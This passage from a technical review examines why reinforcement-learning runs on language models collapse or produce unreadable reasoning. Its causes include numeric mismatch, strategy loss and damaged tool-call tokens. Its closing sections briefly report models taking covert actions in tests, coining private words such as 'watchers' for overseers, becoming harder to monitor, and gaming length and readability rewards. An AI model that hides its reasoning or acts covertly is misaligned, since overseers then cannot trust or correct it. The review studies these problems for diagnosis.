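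$$r_{\text{length}} = -\lambda\,\max(0,\ \ell - B),$$

where $B$ is the budget and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

They prefer this one-sided bound because a model can easily change the length of its traces. If the reward is highest at an extreme length, the model will go to that extreme. A target in the middle also causes trouble, because it pulls every trace toward the same length whether the problem is easy or hard. Below the bound, length doesn't directly affect the reward, so the model can use as much reasoning as the task requires.

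The disappearance of the traces also depended on the judge. If the judge scores answers just as highly when they are written without reasoning, the model loses no reward by dropping it. On hard mathematics, an answer checker would normally discourage this, because a model that skips the reasoning gets more answers wrong. Yet Lee and colleagues' runs had such a checker, and their models still shortened their reasoning until accuracy fell.

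In a related branch, Raj and colleagues also kept normalization from magnifying tiny reward differences by never dividing by less than 0.05. For example, if two wrong responses differ by 1,000 tokens and a penalty of 0.01 is spread over a limit of 8,192 tokens, ordinary normalization gives them advantages of ±1, while the floor of 0.05 reduces these to about ±0.012.

The limit that worked for the image judge also affected only responses over 1,024 tokens. The cosine reward and Lee and colleagues' brevity bonus apply at every length, so a model can always gain by changing the length of its responses in one direction. This favours penalties that start only beyond a generous limit, though the failures with strict truncation show that such a limit can also destabilise training.

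Whether a run needs a length penalty depends on the rest of its reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that length drifted in both directions in one setup. With plain GRPO, responses shrank almost to nothing. With a reward for good reasoning steps and no length penalty, they grew without bound. With both the reward and the penalty, their length stayed steady. A length penalty can therefore stop runaway text, but if responses are already shrinking, it would push the model further toward giving no reasoning at all.

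## Collapses traced to other causes

Training runs can fail much as the proof checker did, with no sign that rewards for bad reasoning were to blame. Researchers have traced similar collapses to rounding differences between two computer programs, the loss of alternative ways to solve a problem, and damage to the markers a model uses to call software tools. The evidence is strongest for rounding, because changing the number format stopped runs from collapsing while the reward stayed the same.

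### Two programs, two probabilities

Reinforcement learning usually runs the same model in two programs. One samples responses as fast as possible, and the other recomputes the probability of each token and updates the model. Both use the same formulas and parameters, but computers round the result of every calculation, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the operations. The order differs because the sampling program produces tokens one at a time, while the training program processes a whole response in parallel, and the two often divide the work differently among chips. They therefore give slightly different probabilities to the same token, which is called the training-inference mismatch.

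Longer responses magnify this gap because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the sampling program's log probability is 0.0005 higher for every token, the gap adds up to 8 over 16,000 tokens, so the two probabilities for the whole response differ by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000. Gaps of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, typically leaving the two probabilities only about 6% apart.

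But sampling makes the gaps lean one way, since the program more often picks tokens whose probability it overestimates. Let $\mu$ be the probability from the sampling program, $\pi$ the one from the training program, and $\rho=\pi/\mu$ their ratio for a sampled token. When the gaps are small, the average gap is about half the variance of the ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\log\frac{\mu}{\pi}\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\rho).$$

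A standard deviation of about 3% in $\rho$ is therefore enough to produce the steady gap of 0.0005.

The mismatch matters because the update is computed as if the training program had sampled each response. GRPO's probability ratio doesn't correct for this, since both of its probabilities normally come from the training program. Engineers can correct for it with importance sampling, which multiplies each response's update by a weight, $\pi/\mu$ for the whole response. These weights vary enormously for long responses, so one version caps them at a constant and another discards any response whose weight exceeds that constant.

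### Changing only the number format

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, reduced the rounding error by changing the number format. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a huge range of values but represents them coarsely, so the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. The older FP16 format covers a smaller range in steps eight times finer, and its next number after 1 is about 1.00098. On long responses, switching to FP16 made the mismatch roughly 24 times smaller.

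The training test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 20 to 80% of its attempts. Every problem was within the model's reach, so a sound training method should get close to 100% on them. Each method ran in two separate software frameworks.

In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one framework and 84% in the other, then collapsed. Reweighting individual tokens, a correction Yao and colleagues had proposed in 2025, delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82% and 88%. GSPO stayed stable for longer, although it doesn't use the sampling program's probabilities. Only the method that discards whole responses stayed stable throughout, but it learned slowly and stopped at 95%. With FP16 in both programs, even a plain policy gradient with importance sampling reached about 99%, and the differences between the methods almost disappeared.

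The researchers also kept BF16 for training and switched only the sampling program to 32-bit numbers. The run didn't collapse, although sampling became nearly three times slower. Coarse arithmetic in the updates therefore wasn't enough to cause the collapse, which came from the disagreement between the training and sampling programs.

This is good evidence that rewards for lucky answers aren't enough on their own to cause collapse, at least in these runs. A model could reach a right answer through bad reasoning in either number format and earn the same reward. The experiments tracked accuracy and mismatch rather than the quality of the text, so they don't show whether the failing models wrote loops or broken sentences.

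The effect also appeared outside the selected problems. A 3-billion-parameter model from another family became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16, and a run that trained only a small set of added parameters collapsed after about 600. The FP16 versions of both kept improving or stayed stable. The mismatch grew before the runs collapsed. For some tokens, one program eventually gave a probability near 1 and the other near 0, although both used identical parameters. Qi and colleagues suspect that a bias in the updates drives this growth but did not establish it.

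### Why the mismatch can grow

In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change the router's choice, so the two programs may send the same token through different experts.

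They argue that the mismatch adds an unintended term to the training objective. Leaving out clipping, the objective becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{J}' \approx \mathcal{J} + \sum_{i,t}\mathrm{Cov}\left(X_{i,t},\ \frac{1}{\rho_{i,t}}\right),$$

where $X_{i,t}$ is what token $t$ of response $i$ would normally contribute. The extra term rises when responses with a positive advantage contain more of the tokens that the sampling program overestimates. Training can pursue that pattern without improving a single answer, and the pursuit widens the mismatch. Dong and colleagues call this objective-level hacking. In ordinary reward hacking a model exploits a flaw in the reward, whereas here the reward can be correct and the flaw lies in how much each token counts.

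Several experiments support this account. Capping the importance weights of individual tokens slowed the growth of the mismatch but didn't stop it. Across three settings, the mismatch grew faster when the clipping of individual tokens was stricter. It didn't grow abnormally with GSPO, which clips whole responses.

The researchers then tried to create the problem in a stable GSPO run. They took every token with a probability below 0.1 and multiplied its weight in the update by 1.2, 2 or 3. The mismatch grew, faster with larger factors, and performance declined irreversibly. Setting the weights of these tokens to zero also made the mismatch grow, but random changes that averaged out to no change did not make it grow. The same difference between consistent and random errors appeared with faulty answer checkers.

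These experiments show that distorted weights can produce both a growing mismatch and a loss of accuracy, but not that the mismatch caused the loss. The distorted weights could have damaged the model directly. Qi and colleagues' change of number format is better evidence on whether the mismatch causes the loss, since it acts on the mismatch itself.

Dong and colleagues also trained a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. Its standard deviation of $\rho$ rose only from 0.01059 to 0.01081, while the mixture-of-experts model's rose from 0.01418 to 0.02664 over the same number of steps. By the approximation above, the increase in the mixture-of-experts model raises the typical discrepancy over 8,000 tokens from a factor of about 2 to about 17. Dense models can fail too, as the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models did in Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs.

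Other groups have tried to make the programs agree. As Dong and colleagues recount, Ma and colleagues (2025) replayed the sampling program's choice of experts during training, and Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab (2025) worked on calculations whose results don't depend on which requests the computer processes together. Both approaches require extra computation or engineering effort.

### Did mismatch affect the proof checker?

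Yang and colleagues do not report checking for mismatch where they describe the training, its settings or the collapses. Mismatch is a less likely cause because they used dense models and started from GSPO, which was more stable than GRPO in both studies of mismatch. However, one of Qi and colleagues' GSPO runs still broke down numerically after 1,200 steps.

Two other choices would have widened the gap. Responses could run to 16,000 tokens, twice the limit in Dong and colleagues' experiments. The sampling program also used weights from one update earlier, so that a second model could screen the text without delaying training. The model generating the text therefore differed from the model being trained, on top of any rounding error.

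The sampling settings may matter more than either. Yang and colleagues used a top-p value of 0.9, which means that the sampling program keeps only the likeliest tokens that together hold at least 90% of the probability. It discards the others and scales up the rest to make 100%. Unless the training program applies the same cut-off, it gives every sampled token a probability that is equal or lower, never higher. The gap in log probability is

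$$\log\mu-\log\pi = -\log(\text{share of probability kept}),$$

which can reach 0.105 for a single token. If the program keeps 99.95% at every token, the gap is already 0.0005, and the whole response is off by the factor of 3,000. Qi and colleagues switched top-p off when they measured the mismatch, so that the two programs' probabilities would be comparable.

Yang and colleagues list the same settings for all three model sizes, and their final recipe trained stably for more than 300 steps. Such a gap is therefore not enough to cause a collapse on its own, though it could have made their earlier runs more fragile.

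A mismatch could cause the checker's sudden loss of accuracy, and possibly its odd text and changes in length. To test for it, Yang and colleagues could run both programs on a fixed set of normal responses, using checkpoints from before and after the first malformed traces. The responses must be fixed because a model that starts to loop writes more predictable tokens, which would by itself change the average gap between the programs. Mismatch would be a likely cause if the gap on the fixed set grew before any malformed traces appeared, and an unlikely one if the gap stayed flat until accuracy fell.

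### When only one method is left

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that collapse occurs because training concentrates on one way of solving each problem until the model can no longer sustain its accuracy.

They define a strategy by how responses influence each other during training. If the model learns from response $o_j$ with advantage $A_j$, the log probability of another response $o_i$ changes by about

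$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q) \approx \eta\,A_j\,U_i^{\top}U_j.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $U_i$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to make $o_i$ more likely. If the product $U_i^{\top}U_j$ is positive, rewarding one response also makes the other more likely. Two responses belong to the same strategy if rewarding either one makes the other more likely and rewarding any other response affects both similarly. On MATH-500 problems, the strategies defined this way roughly matched the solution methods that a language model identified by reading the responses.

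Their first theorem says that as long as accuracy stays above zero and below 100%, training is very likely to put almost all the probability for a given question on one strategy. It covers GRPO, DAPO and GSPO under certain assumptions about learning rate, clipping and response length. The second theorem says that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to reach a given accuracy. For $N$ test questions and accuracy $P$, the minimum grows in proportion to

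$$m\,N^{P-\gamma},$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of strategies available for any question at the start. The term $\gamma$ is the share of questions for which the model's attempts include an answer that would be right for some other question. It is small when answers are varied.

Together, the theorems predict that accuracy can rise while training eliminates strategies, but will fall abruptly once too few strategies remain to support it.

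The second step is less convincing than the first. A model with one reliable method for every question could in principle answer them all, and in the studies of diversity loss described earlier, accuracy sometimes rose while variety shrank. The formula also leaves out a constant factor. Huang, Xu and Li use $m=4$ when they compare it with real models, so going from four strategies to one is only a fourfold loss, which an unknown constant could offset. The theorem therefore doesn't predict when the cliff should come.

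To warn of a collapse, they propose the Mirrored Entanglement Index. Let $v_i$ be the direction in which the model's raw output scores would have to change to make response $i$ more likely. For a group of $G$ responses, the index is

$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\lVert v_1+\dots+v_G\rVert^2}{\lVert v_1\rVert^2+\dots+\lVert v_G\rVert^2}.$$

The index equals 1 when the directions are unrelated and $G$ when they are identical. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above the normal level in models before reinforcement learning. In a GRPO run, the index crossed this threshold early, then surged before accuracy fell. An early alarm leaves time to act, but it would be more useful if we knew how often the index crosses the threshold in runs that do not collapse.

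In experiments with AIME 2026 problems, GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and two versions of GRPO with a penalty for drifting from a reference model all eventually collapsed, in both model families tested. The paper also proposes a remedy, Mesh Learning. Another language model suggests four strategies for each training problem, and the model being trained practises all of them. A penalty applies if correct responses from one strategy gain probability faster than those from the others. With Mesh Learning, Qwen3-4B did not collapse and scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for the best alternatives, a difference of about four problems on a test of 30. Adding the suggested strategies to GRPO without Mesh Learning's penalty left the score at 43.3%, so the gain depended on the penalty. The penalty may also have stabilised training for reasons unrelated to strategies, since it gives extra support to correct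 responses that are falling behind.

The theory fits the proof checker poorly. Huang, Xu and Li expect no cliff in accuracy on GPQA, a science test with four answer choices, because almost any answer is right for some other question. This puts $\gamma$ near 1 and removes the need for many strategies. The same exception should apply to proof checking, which has only two verdicts. A checker might still lose useful ways of examining a proof, but the theorem gives no reason to expect its accuracy to collapse as a result.

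The resemblance is mainly in the accuracy curve, which rises and then drops suddenly. A loss of strategies doesn't by itself explain repeated phrases or broken sentences. Researchers could sort correct traces from before the collapse by method, such as whether the checker tests each step, looks for a counterexample or solves the problem again. This explanation would be more likely if the range of methods narrowed steadily while the text remained fluent, and less likely if malformed traces spread across several methods.

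### Broken markers in tool calls

The collapse that looks most like the proof checker's comes from tool use. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 300 tasks that require calling several software functions, such as one that books a flight. The reward was 1 if the model left the system in the right state and its calls passed a check, and 0 otherwise.

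Models use special control tokens to mark the start and end of a tool call and the end of their turn. The researchers sorted outputs into valid tool calls, normal replies, polluted text and collapsed outputs. Polluted text contains stray or incomplete control tokens, and collapsed outputs consist of little more than these tokens.

When trained with GRPO alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B at first kept tool calls separate from ordinary replies. Fragments of tool-call markers then began to appear in its replies, and eventually most outputs were just markers. The reward dropped suddenly, and the KL divergence spiked and stayed high. Hao and colleagues conclude that training had made certain control tokens far too probable.

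The collapsed model kept some of its ability. On a second benchmark that uses a different format for tool calls, it averaged 24.75%, close to the 26.0% it scored before training. When the same benchmark used the model's usual format, its score fell from 31.6% before training to zero after the collapse. The damage was therefore tied to particular markers, although neither the original nor the collapsed model could do the benchmark's multi-turn tasks in the new format.

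Supervised training on correct examples before reinforcement learning stabilised Qwen2.5-1.5B, but Qwen3-1.7B improved at first and then collapsed. Alternating between the two kinds of training stabilised both models. The table shows average scores on the original benchmark, in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.0 | 1.5 |
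| Supervised training first | 17.25 | 0.0 |
| Alternating, with solutions to failed tasks | 20.0 | 23.25 |
| Alternating, with solutions and written feedback | 25.75 | 19.5 |

Mismatch may also have contributed to the failure of Qwen3-1.7B. To switch off the model's reasoning mode, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section before each action during sampling, then removed it before the update. The two programs therefore calculated probabilities for the same words in different contexts, which produces a much larger gap than rounding would. Hao and colleagues blame a related inconsistency between sampling and the supervised examples, which had no such section. A method that gave the model hints during sampling and removed them before the update also failed, with scores of 0.0% and 0.75%. None of this explains why Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed under plain GRPO, which used neither the hints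 nor the empty section.

The study also does not rule out false positive rewards. In some tasks, the correct response is to ask for missing information without calling any tool. A response that does this but contains a stray marker might still pass both checks and earn a reward of 1. If this happened often enough, training would make polluted text more common in the way Yang and colleagues propose. Hao and colleagues count polluted outputs over time, but separate counts for rewarded and unrewarded responses would show whether polluted outputs were more likely to be rewarded.

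Both collapses began with malformed text, followed by a sudden loss of performance. One of the checker's malformed traces repeats itself about how to format the verdict. Yang and colleagues could test whether their checker had been damaged in the same way by asking the collapsed model for its verdict in a different format. If accuracy recovered, the model could still judge proofs and the problem was with the old format. They had also tried supervised training before reinforcement learning, but dropped it because it made the reasoning worse.

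### Measurements that would separate the causes

A drop in accuracy is little help in finding the cause, because all the failures start or end with such a drop. Measuring what changed first and which responses earned the reward is more informative.

| Possible cause | Signs shared with the proof checker | Measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rewards | Malformed text, then a sudden drop | Accuracy of malformed and clean traces on the same proof | Malformed traces earn at least as much reward as clean ones and spread on those proofs |
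| Training-inference mismatch | Sudden drop after a period of improvement | Probability gap between the two programs on fixed responses | The gap grows before malformed traces appear |
| Loss of strategies | Sudden drop after a period of improvement | Number of distinct methods among correct traces | Methods disappear while the text is still fluent |
| Damaged control tokens | Malformed text, then a sudden drop | Accuracy with a different output format | Accuracy recovers in the new format |

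More than one result could be positive. For example, a mismatch might produce the first malformed traces, and false positive rewards might then make them more common. That would help explain why such traces appear when they do, which the reward alone cannot explain.

The success of Yang and colleagues' text screening doesn't settle the question either. Withholding the reward from a malformed trace makes its tokens less likely in most groups, which should make such traces rarer whatever caused them. A more informative experiment would restart training from a checkpoint shortly before a collapse, with and without the screening, and with and without a close match between the two programs' probabilities. If matching the probabilities prevented collapse in unscreened runs, false positive rewards would not be enough to cause it. If those runs collapsed anyway, mismatch would not be necessary. Each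 combination would need several runs, because Yang and colleagues saw collapses only occasionally.

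## When reasoning becomes hard to read but accuracy holds

Incoherent text does not by itself mean that training will collapse. In several experiments, reinforcement learning filled reasoning traces with stray characters or switched them to another language, while the model's accuracy held or improved.

### Why the reward does not protect readability

If clear and garbled traces lead to the right answer equally often, a binary correctness reward favours neither. Human language develops under pressure to be understandable, because listeners with limited memory have to follow it as they hear it. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) points out that training for mathematics or coding does not guarantee this pressure.

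Reasoning traces are readable at first because models learn from human text. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* therefore assumes that traces start out readable, and it splits the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the trace. With a plain correctness reward, the trace part is zero, so only the model's existing habits, and a KL penalty if there is one, keep the text readable.

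DeepSeek-R1-Zero was an early example. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single trace, which its researchers put down to a base model trained on both languages. For its successor, R1, they added a language consistency reward to the total:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the trace in the target language}}{\text{all words of the trace}}$$

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of a language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model's language became less consistent as training went on, while adding the reward kept it consistent. Mathematics scores were similar either way, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

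### Switching to a stronger language

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) examined language changes more systematically by training three small models with GRPO on translations of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into five languages. The paper calls the resulting language change "cross-lingual collapse", but accuracy rose, so it is not a collapse in the sense used so far.

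Before training, 83% of the words in Llama-3.2-3B's Ukrainian traces were in Ukrainian, and the model got 53.8% of the test problems right. Between about steps 100 and 250, it switched to English. After training, it used almost no Ukrainian and got 70.9% right.

This fits the simple model of malformed traces if English takes the place of the fault. English traces are right more often than Ukrainian ones, so $q$ exceeds $p$, English spreads, and accuracy rises with it. The switch was slow compared with the proof checker's collapse. If growth was even over the 150 steps, the odds of an English word rose by about 3.4% per step, whereas the odds of a malformed trace would have to rise by 60 to 150% per step for such traces to take over a proof checker in 5 to 10 steps.

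How far a model switches seems to depend on how much better it reasons in English. The same Llama model still wrote 94% of its words in Chinese after training on Chinese problems, while OLMo-2-1B, which had learned mainly from English text, largely abandoned all five languages. Qwen-2.5-1.5B also switched more when its training problems were harder. After 2,000 steps of training on easy problems, it still wrote 94% of its words in Korean on GSM8K, but only 14.5% when the researchers mixed in harder ones. Its accuracy on a Korean version of MATH-500 was 46.7% with the harder problems and 27.1% without them, though practice on harder problems may explain part of that difference.

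*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) likewise found more mixing on harder tasks, while final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question. Mixing can help or hurt accuracy. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), forcing a model to reason only in Chinese lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 by 5.6 points but raised it on a set of Chinese exam questions.

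### What it costs to prevent the switch

Three changes to the Ukrainian training kept most of the reasoning in Ukrainian. Two made sampling less random, one by lowering the temperature and the other by leaving out the least likely tokens (top-p). The third was to train on four languages at once. The table shows percentages, and both tests are in Ukrainian.

| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy | Ukrainian words on GSM8K |
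|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8 | 35.6 | 82.9 |
| Trained without restrictions | 70.9 | 47.6 | 0.3 |
| Top-p of 0.8 | 64.2 | 35.8 | 81.9 |
| Temperature of 0.8 | 65.6 | 37.4 | 81.2 |
| Four languages | 63.5 | 33.2 | 79.6 |

On the easier test, the restrictions lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points, which left more than half of the gain from training. On MATH-500, they lowered it by 10 to 14 points, which erased nearly all of the gain. A language consistency reward also prevented the switch and reduced the gain in accuracy.

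The cost should depend on the size of that reward. If Ukrainian text earns a bonus of $\lambda$, switching to English pays only when

$$q - p > \lambda.$$

DeepSeek's researchers added the share of words in the target language to the reward at full weight. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the target language earns as much as a right answer reasoned entirely in another language. In the Ukrainian run, accuracy rose by only 17 points, so a bonus of about 0.2 might have been enough on typical problems.

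These losses come from giving up a language the model is stronger in, rather than from writing clearly. English, for example, is readable to anyone who knows it. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) defines drift as the expected KL divergence from human language, and suggests that mixing languages probably doesn't count because bilingual people do it too.

A penalty for gibberish might reduce accuracy less, but it needs a judge that the model cannot exploit. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* cites an earlier attempt in which models easily exploited the judge. Yang and colleagues applied a similar penalty when they screened their proof checker, and that run stayed stable.

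### Nonsense between correct steps

Researchers on the legibility project tried to produce unreadable but useful reasoning. They used GRPO, with five responses per question, to train two small models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. Another language model, Grok 4 Fast, rated readability from 0 to 100.

They first varied the sampling temperature from 0.9 to 1.5. A temperature of $T$ changes the probability $p_v$ of each token $v$ to

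$$p_v^{(T)} = \frac{p_v^{1/T}}{\sum_u p_u^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose one token has a probability of 99.99% and 100,000 others share the rest equally. Sampling at a temperature of 1.5 raises the others' combined probability to about 9%, so roughly one token in eleven would be nonsense. The reward then favours responses that reach the right answer despite the nonsense tokens.

At a temperature of 1.5, with a bonus for high entropy, several runs on GSM8K produced more and more stray tokens while accuracy held or rose. One response from step 188 of 234 has foreign words and scraps of code scattered through its solution to a babysitting problem, but every line of arithmetic is intact and the answer is right. At 1.3, or without the bonus, the researchers saw little or no nonsense. The bonus was large enough to matter, because with a coefficient of 0.005, an average entropy of 0.69 over 300 tokens adds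 about 1 to the reward, as much as a right answer if that is worth 1.

A longer run on about 64,000 problems had no entropy bonus, so it is better evidence of what correctness rewards do. The model still learned to write some nonsense, mostly in place of filler words, and this persisted at a normal sampling temperature of 1. But these were small models on mostly easy problems, and a harder task might leave less room for distracting text.

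The researchers also varied the KL coefficient from −0.1 to 0.1. A negative value rewards the model for moving away from its starting point. Models often did this in the easiest way, by solving the problem normally and then repeating punctuation or the boxed answer, sometimes for hundreds of tokens. At a low sampling temperature of 0.3, the text often stayed readable even with a coefficient of −0.05.

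Under length budgets, by contrast, the text stayed readable but the reasoning failed. The reward fell with each token a response was over or under its budget. After about 30,000 problems with a budget of 50 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model had mostly stopped calculating. In one example, it states a wrong answer in plain English, then repeats it to reach the required length. In another run, the researchers gradually tightened the budget, and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, although the reasoning was still generally legible.

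A reader who commented on the project also reported that rewarding a target length produced nonsense. The reader had trained a 4-billion-parameter model to forecast events, and its reasoning traces kept getting shorter because the task was too hard. When the reader rewarded traces of about 600 tokens, the text was normal. At about 1,000 tokens it was strange, and at about 1,600 it was complete gibberish. The logs no longer exist, so this report is only anecdotal.

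### Unreadable traces in deployed models

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) found little unreadable text in five reasoning models. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate traces from 0, for gibberish or the wrong language, to 4, for text the user could easily follow. They included only traces with right answers to hard problems, so the scores measure how readable successful reasoning is. The averages ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, and no trace scored below 2. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 99.2%, although it occasionally switched to Chinese.

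Jose (2025) had reported much worse results for R1, but *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* traces them to a faulty installation, and Jose found its evidence convincing. The repeat test used another company's copy of R1 and collected three responses to each of 100 science questions. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of wrong answers from 40.3% to 28.8%. On the questions that had produced the worst traces, wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%.

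It is still unclear whether unreadable passages help the model answer correctly. According to the legibility project, Jose also found that R1's accuracy dropped sharply when he cut the illegible parts out of its traces. Those parts may have been useful, but an edited trace is also unlike anything the model normally writes, which could lower accuracy by itself. Jose adds that illegible reasoning may help a model but still be worse than clear reasoning.

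The Decoder reports that tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research found that OpenAI's models used words such as "marinade" and "vantage" far more often than they appear in ordinary web text. Some words had fairly stable meanings, such as "watchers", which often meant human overseers, while the meanings of others shifted. A word with a stable private meaning probably carries information, unlike the nonsense in the small models. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes difficulty reproducing such text in open models and limits on what language models can detect when used as judges.

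This matters to people who supervise a model by reading its traces. In the same collaboration, OpenAI reported that special training reduced the share of tests in which its o3 model took covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, and said its results relied on being able to read and trust the reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is substantially less monitorable. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its traces were still legible.

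Those disclosures do not show that correctness rewards made the text unreadable. A model can also become harder to monitor by doing more of its reasoning without writing it down. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that even a coherent trace may skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. Supervisors therefore need to check that a trace is complete as well as readable.

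### Telling stable oddity from the start of a collapse

Comparing these runs with the collapses suggests three signs to watch, though none of the studies tested how well they predict a collapse.

The easiest difference to see is speed. The switch to English took up to 150 steps, and nonsense built up gradually in the high-temperature runs, whereas the proof checker and Cheng and colleagues' model collapsed within about 10 steps of the first warning signs. Batch sizes and learning rates differ, so step counts are only roughly comparable, and a sudden acceleration within one run is more informative than any fixed number of steps.

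Changes in response length need closer inspection. The models that repeated punctuation after solving a problem wrote much longer responses without losing accuracy, because the answer came before the repetition. Cheng and colleagues' model may have failed once it began repeating itself before answering. Engineers should therefore track where repetition begins and how many responses reach the length limit without an answer. A sharp fall in length is also a warning sign, even if the text is fluent.

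Accuracy on held-out problems is the most direct test. It rose during the switch to English and fell in the collapses. But it usually drops only after a collapse has begun, so it gives little warning.

When odd text appears, engineers can also sample from the same checkpoint at a lower temperature or with different software, as in the R1 comparison. If the nonsense disappears, the sampling set-up is the likely source. The set-up still needs fixing during training, because the updates would otherwise reinforce any nonsense that appears alongside right answers.
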